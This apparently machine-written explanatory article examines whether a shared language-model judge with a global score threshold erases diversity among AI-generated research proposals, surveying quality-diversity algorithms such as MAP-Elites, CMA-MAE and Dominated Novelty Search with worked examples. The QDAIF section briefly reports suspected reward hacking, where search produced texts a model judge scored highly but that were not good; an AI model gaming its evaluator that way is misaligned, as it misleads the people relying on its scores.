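# Shared quality judges and the loss of diversity among AI research proposals

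## Archives, quality scores and model judges

Automated research systems use language models to do part of a scientist's work, such as proposing projects, writing code, running experiments and drafting reports. Experiments take far more resources than proposals, so many of these systems filter proposals before testing them. The filter is often another language model that scores every proposal for promise.

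Suppose four research agents are looking for ways to make language models cheaper to run, and each writes three proposals. One language model scores all twelve from 1 to 10, and the system drops everything below 6. *AlphaResearch* (2025) describes a real system with this arrangement, in which a single scoring model filters generated ideas for discovering algorithms. Its designers trained that model on peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

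A proposal here is a written plan for a project. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), for example, AI agents design new attention mechanisms (the components a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another). Each proposal states a hypothesis, an expected benefit and an outcome that would falsify the hypothesis, and includes equations and a breakdown of the computation.

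A proposal's descriptor records what kind of proposal it is, separately from how good it is. In the example, the descriptor has two entries: what the project would change (architecture, training procedure or data) and what evidence it would produce (an experiment or a proof). A niche is a region of descriptor space whose members count as the same kind, so the example has six niches. The archive is the set of proposals that the search has kept so far. The judge is the model, person or test that gives the quality score. The judge in the example is a shared judge because it decides for all four agents. The cut-off at 6 is a global threshold, a minimum score that applies to proposals in every niche. Coverage is the number or share of niches that hold at least one surviving proposal.

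| Niche | Scores of its proposals | Survivors at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, experiment | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 4 |
| Training, experiment | 8, 7, 5 | 2 |
| Data, experiment | 5, 5 | 0 |
| Architecture, proof | 5, 4 | 0 |
| Data, proof | 4 | 0 |
| Training, proof | none | 0 |

The agents filled five of the six niches, but only two were still filled after filtering. High diversity among the ideas a system generates therefore doesn't guarantee high diversity among those that survive. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) measures diversity as the share of unique ideas among those generated, so diversity after a filter would have to be measured separately.

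The three emptied niches are a loss only if the low scores were wrong. If the proofs were hopeless, the filter was right to remove them.

### Why the search scores quality at all

Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computation and robotics, returns many different solutions, each good for its kind. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) defines it as producing a large collection of solutions that are as diverse and high-performing as possible and that cover the descriptor space. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated six-legged robot learns to walk in every direction. The descriptor is the robot's position after three seconds of walking, and the quality score measures the error in its orientation. A collection is useful because the single best gait may fail outside the simulator, and because a mediocre gait can lead the search to a better one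 of another kind.

An older algorithm, novelty search, did without quality. It gives each new solution $x$ a novelty score, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $x_1,\dots,x_k$ in the archive:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

and stores the solution if that score passes a set level. This helps where the objective misleads. In a maze where the straight line to the exit ends in a wall, a search that rewards closeness to the exit gets stuck, while a search for new positions eventually gets round. But the archive takes in poor solutions as readily as good ones, and Cully and Demiris point out that in an early variant the first solution of each type kept its place even when the search later found a better one.

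The trouble is worse with research proposals because being different is so easy. An invalid proof or a trivial experiment on an odd combination of topics can be very far from everything else in the archive. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues came close to testing this in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). They distilled 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring concepts, used each of six methods to choose 300 combinations of three concepts, and had a language model write combinations up as proposals. Random choice gave the most diverse set. They then put ten ideas from each of four methods through an automated pipeline that refined the idea, ran small experiments and wrote a report. The reports from random combinations came last, with an average rank percentile of 0.295, against 0.495 to 0.633 for the other methods.

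That result relies on a language model's ranking of the reports. In a check on ten pairs of reports, the model agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Ten human raters who read the proposals beforehand, however, gave the random ones an average of 3.75, slightly above the 3.68 for those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten ratings per method is very few. Still, the weakness of the random ideas hardly showed in the written proposals and was clear after some work on them. That is a reason to want a quality score, but also to be wary of one based on the written proposal alone.

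For a walking robot the quality score is a measurement, since the simulator reports the speed or the error. Measuring the quality of a research proposal means doing the research. *AIM* (2026), on the management of ideas in automated research, sets this out as a budget problem. If $f(x)$ is the performance that idea $x$ reaches once someone has implemented and tested it, $c(x)$ the cost of doing so, and $B$ the total budget, the system has to choose ideas $x_1,\dots,x_n$ so as to

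$$\text{maximise } \max_i f(x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i c(x_i) \le B.$$

Only the best result counts, so one success makes up for many failures. But $f$ isn't known in advance, so the system needs an estimate of it to decide where to start. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), for which human researchers carried out ideas written by people and by models, proposes using "proxy reward models" to estimate how well an idea will work without fully implementing it. *HARPA* (2025) reports on one such model, trained on records of which proposals had succeeded or failed when an automated system executed them. The score in the opening example is a prediction of this sort, though usually based on less evidence.

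### How a language model scores a proposal

In rubric scoring, the judge reads one proposal at a time and marks it on a fixed list of criteria. The prompt in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tells the model to act as an extremely demanding reviewer and give marks from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. If the system averages them, 9 for significance and 3 for feasibility count the same as 6 for both, so a long shot can get the same score as a safe, middling project.

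A rubric score is an absolute number, so a threshold can apply to it directly. *TrustResearcher* (2025) describes a system in which two reviewing agents score ideas from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The system keeps every idea above the threshold, even if there are more than it aimed for, and if too few pass, it fills the remaining places with the best of the rest. This rule maintains the number of ideas but does nothing to preserve the number of different kinds.

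AlphaResearch also uses a model as a judge, but trains it instead of giving it a rubric. It fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ICLR review records from 2017 to 2024. The judge then classified unseen ideas from ICLR 2025 as good or bad, where "good" meant that ICLR's reviewers had favoured them. Its accuracy was 72%, higher than that of the human annotators and the models without this fine-tuning in the comparison.

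Pairwise scoring asks only which of two proposals is better. After enough comparisons the wins turn into a ranking. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation* uses a Swiss-system tournament, a format borrowed from chess in which entrants with similar records meet in each round; the winner of a comparison gets a point, and ideas with five points or more count as high-scoring. A more statistical route is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

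$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Fitting the strengths to the recorded wins puts everything on one scale. *Ideation Arena* (2026) does this with human experts' votes to rate the systems that wrote the proposals. Among closely matched systems, the experts chose the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, so human judges are sensitive to presentation too.

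Pairwise scores are relative, so a proposal's rank depends on what else is in the pool. An unusual proposal may rank differently when compared only with similar proposals than when compared with the whole pool. Some studies combine absolute and relative judgments. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), four language models first score 70 proposals on six criteria and then rank the proposals that answer the same research question.

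### Why one model scores for every agent

The most obvious reason to use a shared model judge is expense. Artiles and colleagues needed thousands of pairwise judgments from people with advanced degrees and a working knowledge of the field. They could not get that many expert raters, so they used language models for the larger comparisons. A shared judge also makes scores comparable. If agents compete for the same computing budget, their proposals need scores on one scale. One model may well give a 7 to a proposal that another would give a 5, and using a single judge avoids having to convert between their scores.

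The volume of proposals also matters. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, says that by Anthropic's own count about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The count doesn't show how many of the agents propose projects or how anyone selects among the proposals. But if a tenth of them each wrote one proposal a day and a reader needed twenty minutes for each, reading them all would take a thousand hours a day.

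*IdeaScientist* (2026) explains in unusual detail how it chose its main model judge. It first compared several model judges with two human experts on 50 proposals. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, so these models were about as good a guide to human scoring as a second human. It then chose Qwen3.6-27B because that model agreed closely with the consensus of all the model judges and showed a negligible tendency to favour proposals from its own model family. Checking for self-preference is sensible, given that *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that model judges gave high novelty marks to research questions written by models and preferred them to questions anchored in human authors' papers. Agreement with the consensus is a more awkward criterion,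 because if all the judges underrate the same kind of proposal, the chosen judge will too.

Funders of research by humans have been more cautious with model judges. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a scheme that rejects an application without full review only when a language model and two human reviewers all find it weak.

### Counting niches and the Vendi score

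Coverage is the simpler of two common measures of diversity. With $M$ niches in all,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of niches with at least one surviving proposal}}{M},$$

which in the example falls from 5/6 to 2/6. The result depends on where someone drew the boundaries. Merge experiments and proofs, and the same twelve proposals occupy three niches out of three before the filter and two after it.

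Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, make this objection to counting bins and offer a measure that needs none. It starts from a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two completely different ones. For $n$ proposals the similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. Dividing it by $n$ normalises it, so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ add up to 1 and behave like a probability distribution. The Vendi score is the exponential of that distribution's entropy:

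$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

It reads as an effective number of different items, from 1 when all are identical to $n$ when none have anything in common.

Two proposals are enough to show how the Vendi score works. If their similarity is $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Artiles and colleagues compute similarity from shared concepts, so two three-concept ideas have a similarity of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 when they share none, one, two or all three. With no shared concepts, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. With one, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4 and the score is 1.96. With two, they are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. Identical ideas have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1, so the two documents count as one idea. On the same measure, 300 combinations that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose in 300 separate calls amounted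 to 56.5 distinct ideas.

The Vendi score also accounts for crowding, which coverage does not. An archive with a hundred proposals in one niche and one in each of four others covers five niches, but its Vendi score is only about 1.2 if proposals are treated as identical within a niche and wholly different across niches. Under the same assumption, the filter in the opening example lowers the score from about 4.6 to 1.9. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, reports that computing the score generally takes on the order of $n^2d + n^3$ operations for $n$ items, where $d$ is the length of the numerical vector that represents each item. This is negligible for 300 proposals but a burden for 100,000, although Friedman and Dieng give a faster method for similarities computed directly from short vectors. People still have to choose the similarity function, just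 as they have to choose the niches. Neither measure accounts for quality, so Friedman and Dieng want the Vendi score used alongside a quality metric.

### The dispute over the filter

Views differ on whether the quality filter can undo the diversity that the search is meant to create. One view is that it can't if each proposal competes only with similar proposals. This is called local competition, and archive rules such as MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution in each niche, rely on it. The opposing view is that a shared judge with a global threshold restores consensus anyway, because the judge may have a typicality bias, meaning that it tends to score familiar kinds of proposal above equally promising unfamiliar ones.

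The proposed remedies also differ. Some would put all the effort into one accurate judge, because they think several less accurate ones only add noise. Others favour heterogeneous evaluation, in which judges differ in model, training, criteria or information, so that one judge can keep a proposal that another underrates. Advocates of delayed evaluation would not discard a proposal until someone has developed or tested it. Those most sceptical of scoring would use the judge only to remove clearly unsound proposals and would choose among the rest by lottery.

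## The view that competition within niches protects diversity

Quality-diversity algorithms rely on local competition to keep a quality filter from destroying diversity. Even if a judge gives a whole kind of research very low scores, the archive still keeps the best proposal of that kind. How well this works depends on the archive rule, which determines which proposals compete with each other.

Six invented proposals show how the main rules differ. Each has a score out of 10 and a descriptor between 0 and 1, such as the share of the project that is theory.

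| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A, B and C are similar, mostly experimental projects. D and E mix experiments with theory, and F is almost pure theory.

Global selection ranks all six and keeps the best three, A, B and C. An evolutionary algorithm (a search that repeatedly modifies its current solutions and selects among the results) would then build its next proposals from those three, which all lie in a narrow strip of the descriptor space. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, blame this kind of selection for a common failure in simulations that evolve virtual creatures, where each run tends to end with a single body plan. All the creatures compete on one measure, such as distance travelled,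 so the body plan that is easiest to get moving displaces the others.

They object that some niches allow higher fitness than others. A cheetah's body suits fast travel better than an ant's, though both animals move in interesting ways. Similarly, a theoretical project may never score as well on feasibility as a small experiment, but that gap doesn't help choose between two theoretical projects.

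*Quality Diversity* (2016) says a search should maximise quality separately in every niche and put diversity ahead of quality. It criticises methods that reward novelty and overall quality side by side, because the quality reward still pulls the search towards the highest-scoring regions.

### Novelty search with local competition

Lehman and Stanley replaced the global score with a local one. For each solution $x$, the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in descriptor space and counts how many of them $x$ outperforms:

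$$LC(x) = \big|\{\,i \in N_k(x) : f(x) > f(x_i)\,\}\big|$$

where $f$ is the score and $N_k(x)$ the set of neighbours. It combines this count with the novelty score that novelty search uses, and favours solutions that no other solution dominates. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them.

With two neighbours each, the six proposals get these values:

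| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Neighbours outperformed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

D scores only 5, but it has the highest possible local score because it outscores its nearest neighbours, E and F. It dominates A, which has the same local score but is less novel, as well as B, C and E. F outperforms none of its neighbours, but nothing dominates it because it is the most novel of the six. D and F are therefore in the first group, while A, the proposal with the best score, is in the second group with E.

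Lehman and Stanley accept lower peak fitness in exchange for diversity. They report that the fittest creatures were less fit under local competition than under global competition, because a population of fixed size has to cover more niches, but that a single run found a wider range of body plans that worked. The quality score was walking speed, and the descriptor recorded a creature's height, mass and number of active joints. According to Cully and Demiris, the final population contained 1,000 different species, from slow, heavy quadrupeds to light one-legged hoppers.

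On some tasks, though, local competition finds good results that a direct search misses. In *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018) tested several algorithms on 60 computer-generated mazes that a simulated robot had to cross. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal never found a solution in 50 runs per maze, while novelty search with local competition found one in an average of about 6 of the 50 runs. However, the researchers had generated more than 800 mazes and kept only those where the direct search failed every time and local competition succeeded at least once. In 20 of the 60, local competition succeeded exactly once. The experiment shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are among research questions.

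### MAP-Elites and the harsh judge

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave each niche a reserved place. In their algorithm, MAP-Elites, the user chooses the features that matter and cuts the descriptor space into cells, each of which holds at most one solution. The algorithm starts from a batch of random solutions and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of its solution.
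2. Record the copy's descriptor and its score.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant, and in the latter case discard the occupant.

With four equal cells, A, B and C fall in the first cell (0 to 0.25), D and E in the third and F in the fourth. MAP-Elites keeps A, D and F, so coverage is 3/4. The judge didn't necessarily cause the second cell to be empty. Mouret and Clune note that there may be no possible solution with those features, or that the search may have failed to find one.

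Now suppose the judge is unfair to a whole cell $c$ and takes $b_c$ points off everything in it. The winner of the cell is

$$\arg\max_{x \in c}\,[f(x) - b_c] = \arg\max_{x \in c} f(x),$$

because the same amount comes off every competitor. If D and E each lose 3 points, they have 2 and 1, and D still wins. F has no rival in its cell and would keep its place with a score of zero. The deduction can differ from cell to cell, and in fact any change that preserves the order of the scores within each cell leaves the archive exactly as it was.

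The argument for local competition depends mostly on this invariance. It follows from the rule itself, so it applies as much to a language model marking research proposals as to a simulator measuring speed. If a judge's typicality bias amounts to a fixed deduction for each unfamiliar kind of project, MAP-Elites cancels it completely, but it does not help when the judge misranks proposals within a cell.

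The invariance also applies to what the search tries next. Because MAP-Elites picks the parent of the next proposal at random, A, D and F each have a one-in-three chance of being chosen despite their scores of 9, 5 and 3. Cully and Demiris criticize random choice in large archives because each solution's chance of being picked shrinks as the archive grows. They propose a "curiosity score" for each solution, which typically rises by 1 when one of its offspring enters the archive and falls by 0.5 when one doesn't, and they report that algorithms using it outperformed all the others they tested. In a grid, this score depends only on which solutions win within each cell, so a uniform deduction doesn't change it either. Picking parents by quality, another option they discuss, would make the choice depend on how the judge scores solutions in different cells.

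A global threshold removes the protection. If every proposal must score at least 6 to enter the grid, only A is left and coverage drops to 1/4. The grid still compares proposals only within their niches, but the threshold excludes D and F before that comparison.

Another argument for MAP-Elites is that a weak solution in one cell can lead to a strong one in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches of each cell did. They also say that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall winner than ordinary optimisation does. This is more optimistic than Lehman and Stanley's admission about top fitness, although Mouret and Clune call their own experiments preliminary. However, Cully and Demiris describe an experiment in which researchers erased all but 10 solutions from a MAP-Elites archive every 100,000 generations. In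 some set-ups, this led to 20% more filled cells and 50% higher average quality. So keeping the winner of every niche at all times isn't always the best way to fill niches in the long run.

### Archives that use distance

Someone has to draw a grid's borders in advance, which distance-threshold archives avoid. Such an archive accepts a new solution without competition if it is farther than some distance $l$ from everything already there. Otherwise, the new solution competes with its nearest neighbour.

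An early version of this approach let a proposal replace a close neighbour with a lower score, and Cully and Demiris describe how this eroded the edges of the archive. Suppose the archive holds A, D and F, and a new proposal G at 0.85 scores 4 but isn't novel enough to enter outright. G replaces its nearest neighbour, F, and the most theoretical proposal in the archive is now at 0.85. A proposal at 0.78 with a score of 4.5 could then replace G. If high scores are easier to get in the middle of the space, the archive slowly shrinks towards the middle, even though each replacement compares only close neighbours. This happened in experiments with walking robots, where an older archive that never replaced anything covered more of the descriptor space than one with replacement, though its solutions performed worse.

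Cully and Demiris wrote a stricter rule to prevent this. A newcomer $x_1$ can replace its nearest neighbour $x_2$ only if it is farther than $l$ from its second-nearest neighbour and also meets three conditions on novelty $N$ and quality $Q$:

$$N(x_1) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,N(x_2)$$

$$Q(x_1) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,Q(x_2)$$

$$\big(N(x_1)-N(x_2)\big)\,Q(x_2) > -\big(Q(x_1)-Q(x_2)\big)\,N(x_2)$$

When novelty and quality are positive, dividing the last condition by $N(x_2)\,Q(x_2)$ makes it easier to read:

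$$\frac{N(x_1)-N(x_2)}{N(x_2)} + \frac{Q(x_1)-Q(x_2)}{Q(x_2)} > 0.$$

The percentage gain on one measure has to exceed the percentage loss on the other, and the first two conditions limit any loss to $\varepsilon$.

In this example, $l = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and novelty is the distance to the nearest other member of the archive. F is 0.35 from D and G is 0.25 from D, so G would be 29% less novel than F. The rule keeps F and rejects G, even though G's score is 33% higher. If the original six proposals arrive in reverse order, F and E both enter because they are 0.30 apart. D then replaces E, C enters, B replaces C and A replaces B, so this archive also ends up with A, D and F.

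But a rule that compares percentages depends on how high the scores are. Suppose H, with a novelty of 0.92 and a score of 3.2, challenges F, which scores 3. H is about 9% less novel and 7% better, so F keeps its place. If the judge takes one point off both scores, H is 10% better and replaces F. The same deduction would make no difference in MAP-Elites. Harsh marking of theory therefore increases the percentage differences between theoretical proposals.

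### A rising threshold in each cell

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, keep the grid but let each cell's standard rise gradually. In their algorithm, CMA-MAE, every cell $e$ has an acceptance threshold $t_e$, which starts at a common value $min_f$. A new solution with score $f$ enters the cell if $f > t_e$, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards that score:

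$$t_e \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t_e + \alpha f$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the threshold equals the occupant's score, as in MAP-Elites. With $\alpha = 0$ it never moves.

If $min_f = 0$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the proposals arrive in alphabetical order, A enters the first cell and raises the threshold to 4.5. B scores 8, which is above the threshold, so it replaces A and the threshold rises to 6.25. C then replaces B with a score of 7, and the threshold ends at 6.625. The cell now contains the worst of its three proposals. The soft threshold allows this because its purpose is to guide the search. CMA-MAE moves towards solutions with a large improvement, $f - t_e$. B counts as an improvement of 3.5, so the search spends longer in a promising region, whereas under a strict rule B would bring no improvement after A and the search would tend to leave. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also keep the best solution from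 each cell, which here would be A, for their comparisons.

The high standard in the first cell has no effect on the others. D raises the third cell's threshold to 2.5 and E then raises it to 3.25, while F leaves the fourth cell's at 1.5. Fontaine and Nikolaidis contrast these separate thresholds with minimal-criterion search, which applies one standard to every proposal. As long as $min_f$ is below every score, the best proposal in each cell is always accepted, because the threshold is a weighted average of $min_f$ and earlier scores from that cell, and the best proposal beats them all. But all the cells share the same $min_f$, and setting it to 6 would shut out D, E and F just as a global threshold does. Deductions also affect the steering even when they don't change a cell's winner. If the judge takes 3 points off D, its improvement on arrival falls from 5 to 2.

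The soft threshold is useful when a judge gives nearly everything the same mark. If every solution scores $s$, a strict rule gives the search no guidance once a cell is full. In CMA-MAE, the improvement still available in a cell after $n$ acceptances is

$$s - t_e = (1-\alpha)^n\,(s - min_f),$$

which gets smaller with each visit. The largest improvement is therefore always in the least visited cell, and the search spreads out. On a benchmark with a flat objective, CMA-MAE covered 79% of the cells, against 47% for MAP-Elites and 35% for CMA-ME, the authors' earlier algorithm with strict replacement. On a similar task with a smoothly varying objective the figures were 83%, 51% and 43%. The gain was much smaller for a simulated robot arm, at 79% against 74% for MAP-Elites, but there the arm's length limits coverage to about 80%.

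The exact value of $\alpha$ mattered little between the extremes. On the smoothly varying task, values from 0.001 to 0.1 all gave coverage of at least 76%, while 0 gave 6% and 1 gave 44%. In all of these tasks the score comes from a formula, so the results show how well the algorithm searches but not how it would perform with a fallible judge.

### Dominated Novelty Search

Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, remove both the grid and the distance threshold. They point out that applying an archive rule is equivalent to changing the scores and then selecting the highest. MAP-Elites, for example, leaves the best score in each cell unchanged and sets all the others to minus infinity. Local competition can therefore be treated as a function that researchers can redesign.

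Their function has three steps. For each solution $i$, it finds every solution with a better score:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{\,j : f_j > f_i\,\}$$

It then measures how far away each of those is in descriptor space, $d_{ij} = \lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{d}_j \rVert$. Finally, it replaces the original score with the average distance to the $k$ nearest of them, whose indices form the set $\mathcal{K}_i$:

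$$\tilde{f}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}_i} d_{ij} & \text{if } \mathcal{D}_i \text{ is not empty}\\[2ex] +\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If fewer than $k$ solutions have a better score, the function uses all of them. A solution does well by being far from anything that outscores it.

With one neighbour, each proposal's score is its distance from the nearest better proposal. A scores infinity because no proposal is better. B, C and E each score 0.05, measured from A, B and D respectively. D scores 0.40, measured from C, and F scores 0.30, measured from E. An archive with three places therefore keeps A, D and F, the same three as MAP-Elites, without anyone having to set boundaries between niches.

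This rule strongly protects an isolated proposal. With one neighbour, no score can reduce the proposal's value below the distance to its nearest neighbour of any quality. F already has the lowest score of the six, so a harsher judge could not reduce its value below 0.30.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared Dominated Novelty Search with MAP-Elites, a distance-threshold archive and Cluster-Elites, a method that moves its cells to follow the solutions found so far. They ran each experiment ten times and scored all the results on randomly drawn grids. On three tasks with simulated walking robots, Dominated Novelty Search had better coverage than the distance-threshold archive and Cluster-Elites, and a better QD score, which adds up the quality found across the niches. It did clearly better than MAP-Elites on two of the tasks, Walker and Ant Blocks, and about the same on the third, Ant.

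They attribute the difference to the shape of the space. In Ant Blocks, where the descriptor is the robot's final position, obstacles make some positions unreachable, which wastes the corresponding grid cells. Plain Ant has no obstacles, so the grid fits it well. They also tested a maze in which the descriptor lists the robot's position at many points along its route. Most combinations of positions are impossible in the maze, and their method beat MAP-Elites there at every level of detail. The space of research proposals is probably more like the maze than plain Ant, since nobody knows its limits and many combinations of topic and method make no sense.

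### Comparisons across a border

Rules that compare a proposal with its neighbours lack the exact invariance of MAP-Elites, because the neighbours may belong to a different cell. Suppose again that the judge takes 3 points off D and E and leaves the other scores unchanged. In novelty search with local competition, F now outperforms both of its neighbours, and D outperforms only one of its neighbours. F dominates every other proposal, and D drops to the second group.

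In Dominated Novelty Search, F now scores higher than D and is 0.35 away from it, so D's value falls from 0.40 to 0.35. D and E no longer score higher than F, so F's value rises from 0.30 to 0.75. The selection stays the same if there are three places, but D loses its place if there are only two.

| Rule | Selected on the original scores | Selected with 3 points off D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest scores | A, B, C | A, B, C |
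| MAP-Elites, four cells | A, D, F | A, D, F |
| MAP-Elites with a global threshold of 5 | A, D | A |
| Novelty search with local competition, first group | D, F | F |
| Dominated Novelty Search, two places | A, D | A, F |

The reason is visible in a single comparison. If $x$ is in cell $c$ and $y$ in cell $c'$, then $x$ still beats $y$ after the deductions only if

$$f(x) - f(y) > b_c - b_{c'}.$$

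When the two proposals are in the same cell, the right-hand side is zero and the deduction cancels out. When they are in neighbouring cells, the outcome depends on how differently the judge treats those cells. If the judge becomes gradually harsher from experiment to theory, the two proposals lose nearly the same amount and few comparisons change. If it marks down everything that contains a proof, comparisons between proposals with and without proofs can easily change.

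MAP-Elites gives exact protection only to the cells someone has chosen. A border at 0.62 would put D and E in separate cells, so both would survive, while a single cell for everything above 0.5 would make F compete with D and lose. The neighbour-based rules avoid such arbitrary outcomes but give a weaker guarantee.

### A language model as judge of quality and kind

In most of the experiments so far, a program measured both the quality and the descriptor. Nobody can write such a program for a story or a research proposal. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an early attempt to use a language model for both measurements, tested on creative writing. The method, QDAIF, is a version of MAP-Elites in which a language model writes new texts, with texts from the archive as examples in its prompt, and a language model also evaluates the new texts.

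The method scores quality by asking the evaluating model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story about the requested topic, and taking the logarithm of the probability of one answer relative to the other. It finds the descriptor the same way. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based food, it asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative. For short stories about a spy and a politician, it asks about genre (romance or horror), ending (happy or tragic) or both. The researchers made the cells narrower towards the extremes because equal steps in the model's probabilities didn't correspond to equal changes in how the texts read.

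The QDAIF paper ran each method five times, for 2,000 iterations each. One baseline kept the 100 texts with the highest quality scores and built new ones from those, which is global selection with the same kind of judge. Others generated texts from fixed or shuffled examples without selection. QDAIF had significantly higher QD scores than all of them in both the opinion and story tasks. The quality-only baseline did no better than the methods without selection, and on story genre it was often worse.

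Those QD scores come from the same model feedback that QDAIF was optimising, so the human ratings are a more independent check. The paper's co-authors and some colleagues rated selected texts without knowing which method had produced them. On a QD score computed from their ratings, QDAIF and the fixed-example baseline were nearly tied at 0.772 and 0.767, and the baseline's texts had the higher average quality (4.13 against 3.90). QDAIF had a clearer advantage over the quality-only baseline, which selects globally and had a human QD score of 0.650 and an average quality of 3.53. For QDAIF's texts, the model's label for the kind of text matched the human raters' label in 83% of cases, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (80%).

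In a separate experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into five genres and five tones. After 200 iterations, QDAIF had a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for generating 200 poems independently of this process and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one seed poem. Some of the 25 combinations of genre and tone still had no poems, including some for limericks. The researchers then told the model which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This helped, but asking for a new poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well, though QDAIF did better with an older version of GPT-4. So when a model understands the names of the niches, much of the diversity can come from naming them in the prompt.

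QDAIF uses the MAP-Elites rule, which keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so the best horror story would keep its place even if the model consistently rated horror below romance. The limits the researchers describe involve other kinds of error. They suspect reward hacking, meaning that the search found texts that the model scored highly but that weren't good. The model's quality scores mostly matched human opinion, but less closely for texts scored between 0.995 and 1, and the rule will eventually be choosing among such texts. As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest using an ensemble of different models, hoping that their blind spots would be uncorrelated.

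The other limit is that people have to specify the kinds of diversity they want, and the search doesn't look for any others. When the researchers asked for variety in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. An archive of research proposals organised by topic could likewise reach full coverage with the same experimental design in every cell.

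Some later systems for generating research ideas, such as AlphaResearch and TrustResearcher, have a model judge but no such cells, so an unusual proposal has no protected place. Dominated Novelty Search partly reduces the need to specify diversity by hand, because it can use descriptors that a model learns during the search. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that it beat the other methods they could apply with learned descriptors, but they tested this on a simulated robot's routes through a maze, where no judge had to estimate the quality score.

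## The view that a shared threshold restores consensus

Local competition can protect only the proposals that reach the archive. The argument that a shared judge undoes a search's diversity starts from this point and has three premises: the judge has a typicality bias, a global threshold applies to every proposal, and all the research agents share the judge.

If all three hold, agents with different prompts, models and starting points tend to lose the same niches and end up with the same kinds of project. Adding more agents doesn't bring the missing kinds back.

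Anyone can check a system's code to see whether it has a global threshold and a shared judge, because these are design choices. Whether the judge underrates unfamiliar niches is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between judges. The claim about adding agents is also partly empirical, because it depends on how much the new agents' proposals differ from the existing ones.

### A model with ten niches

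A simple model shows how much damage such a judge could do. Proposal $i$ in niche $c$ gets the score

$$s_i = q_i - b_c + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its true promise (how well the project would turn out if someone carried it out), $b_c$ is the judge's penalty for that niche and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The model resembles an older one about hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, assume that two groups of applicants have the same distribution of potential, but that a committee divides the potential of everyone in one group by a factor greater than 1. On a logarithmic scale that division becomes a subtraction, like the penalty here.

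The following numbers are illustrative. There are ten niches with ten proposals each, and true promise follows a standard normal distribution in every niche, so no niche is better than another. The threshold is 1 and there is no random error. Five niches are familiar and have no penalty. The other five have a penalty of 1, so a proposal there needs a true promise of 2 to pass.

In a familiar niche 15.9% of proposals pass, and in an unfamiliar one 2.3%. If a proposal passes with probability $p$, the probability that a niche keeps at least one of its ten is

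$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which comes to 0.82 for a familiar niche and 0.21 for an unfamiliar one. Without the penalty, the expected coverage would be 8.2 niches. With it, coverage falls to 5.1, made up of 4.1 familiar niches and 1.0 unfamiliar one, and 87% of the survivors come from familiar niches. Of the unfamiliar niches that end up empty, 78% contained at least one proposal that would have passed without the penalty.

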